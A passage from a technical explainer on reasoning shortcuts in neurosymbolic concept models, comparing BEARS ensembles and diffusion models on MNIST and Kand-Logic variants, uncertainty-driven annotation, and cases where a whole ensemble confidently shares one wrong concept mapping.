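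On MNIST-EvenOdd, BEARS still misread almost every digit, but with much lower confidence. Because its accuracy was near zero, its calibration error of 0.29 is roughly its average confidence. The conditional diffusion model's concept accuracy of 20% is also less of an improvement than it seems, because the training sums allow six readings of each digit, and choosing one at random would be right 17% of the time. On MNIST-Half, choosing at random would be right 62% of the time, and both diffusion models did better than that.

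Neither method made the labels reliable on new pairs. This is somewhat surprising for MNIST-EvenOdd, because a model that gave equal weight to all 36 readings could in principle predict about half of the sums of an even and an odd digit. Wrong readings often cancel out, and the correct sum is then the most probable one. The diffusion models predicted almost none of these sums, possibly because they had learned from the training pairs that the digits always add up to 6, 10 or 12, and applied this to pairs with odd sums.

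The two methods also differ in the computation they need. BEARS trains and stores several networks, while a diffusion model has one network that it must run repeatedly, up to once per concept for each sample. For the 21 driving concepts, that could mean 21 runs per sample and several samples per frame. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues list the same two approaches, ensembles and diffusion, as the ways to build awareness.

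### Using uncertainty to choose annotations

If a model's uncertainty shows where shortcuts remain, developers can use it to decide which concepts to label. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a version of Kand-Logic. They first gave DeepProbLog labels for ten red squares, which let it predict the task labels well through a shortcut. In each round after that, they requested the shape and colour of the ten figures with the highest concept entropy.

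With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 label requests. Ordinary DeepProbLog levelled off at about 75%, as did a model that received labels for randomly chosen figures. A standard model is confident about nearly everything, so its entropy is of little use for choosing which figures to label. The other two strategies never reached 90%, so the experiment doesn't measure how many annotations BEARS saves.

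It also compares an ensemble with single networks, so part of the gain may come from the ensemble rather than the choice of figures. And 50 is a lot for this task. On Andolfi and Giunchiglia's version of Kand-Logic, pretraining on nine labelled figures, one of each kind, was enough to give DeepProbLog similarly good concepts. A developer who can list all the combinations may do better by labelling one of each. Uncertainty should be more useful when there are too many combinations to list, as in driving, but Marconato and colleagues did not test it there.

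### When the whole ensemble is wrong

An ensemble reveals a shortcut only if its members disagree about it. Marconato and colleagues found that when the weights γ₁ and γ₂ were too small, the members tended to converge on the same shortcut, which left the ensemble as overconfident as a single model. When the weights were too large, the members differed but could fit the labels less well. The developer has to choose weights between these extremes without concept labels, for example by picking those that give the most disagreement among models with good label accuracy.

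Disagreement can also appear in the wrong place. Suppose an ensemble consists of the two faulty driving extractors from the first section, one that swaps pedestrians and red lights and one that merges them.

| On the road | Swapped extractor | Merged extractor | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | nothing | certain, correct |
| Pedestrian only | red light | red light | **certain, wrong** |
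| Red light only | pedestrian | red light | uncertain |
| Pedestrian and red light | both | red light | uncertain |

The ensemble's members disagree in two of the four scenes, which appears to reflect the ambiguity of its concepts. But the ensemble classifies a lone pedestrian as a red light with certainty, so in an emergency the ambulance would not stop for the pedestrian.

A larger ensemble makes such gaps less likely, but the theoretical guarantee of full coverage may require as many members as there are remappings that fit the labels. Marconato and colleagues counted about 10⁹⁰³ shortcuts in BDD-OIA and used an ensemble of 20 members.

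Choosing which frames to annotate by uncertainty would not correct the mistake in the table directly, because the developer would label frames with red lights and skip those with only a pedestrian. To find errors that all members of the ensemble share, the developer also has to label some frames the ensemble is certain about.
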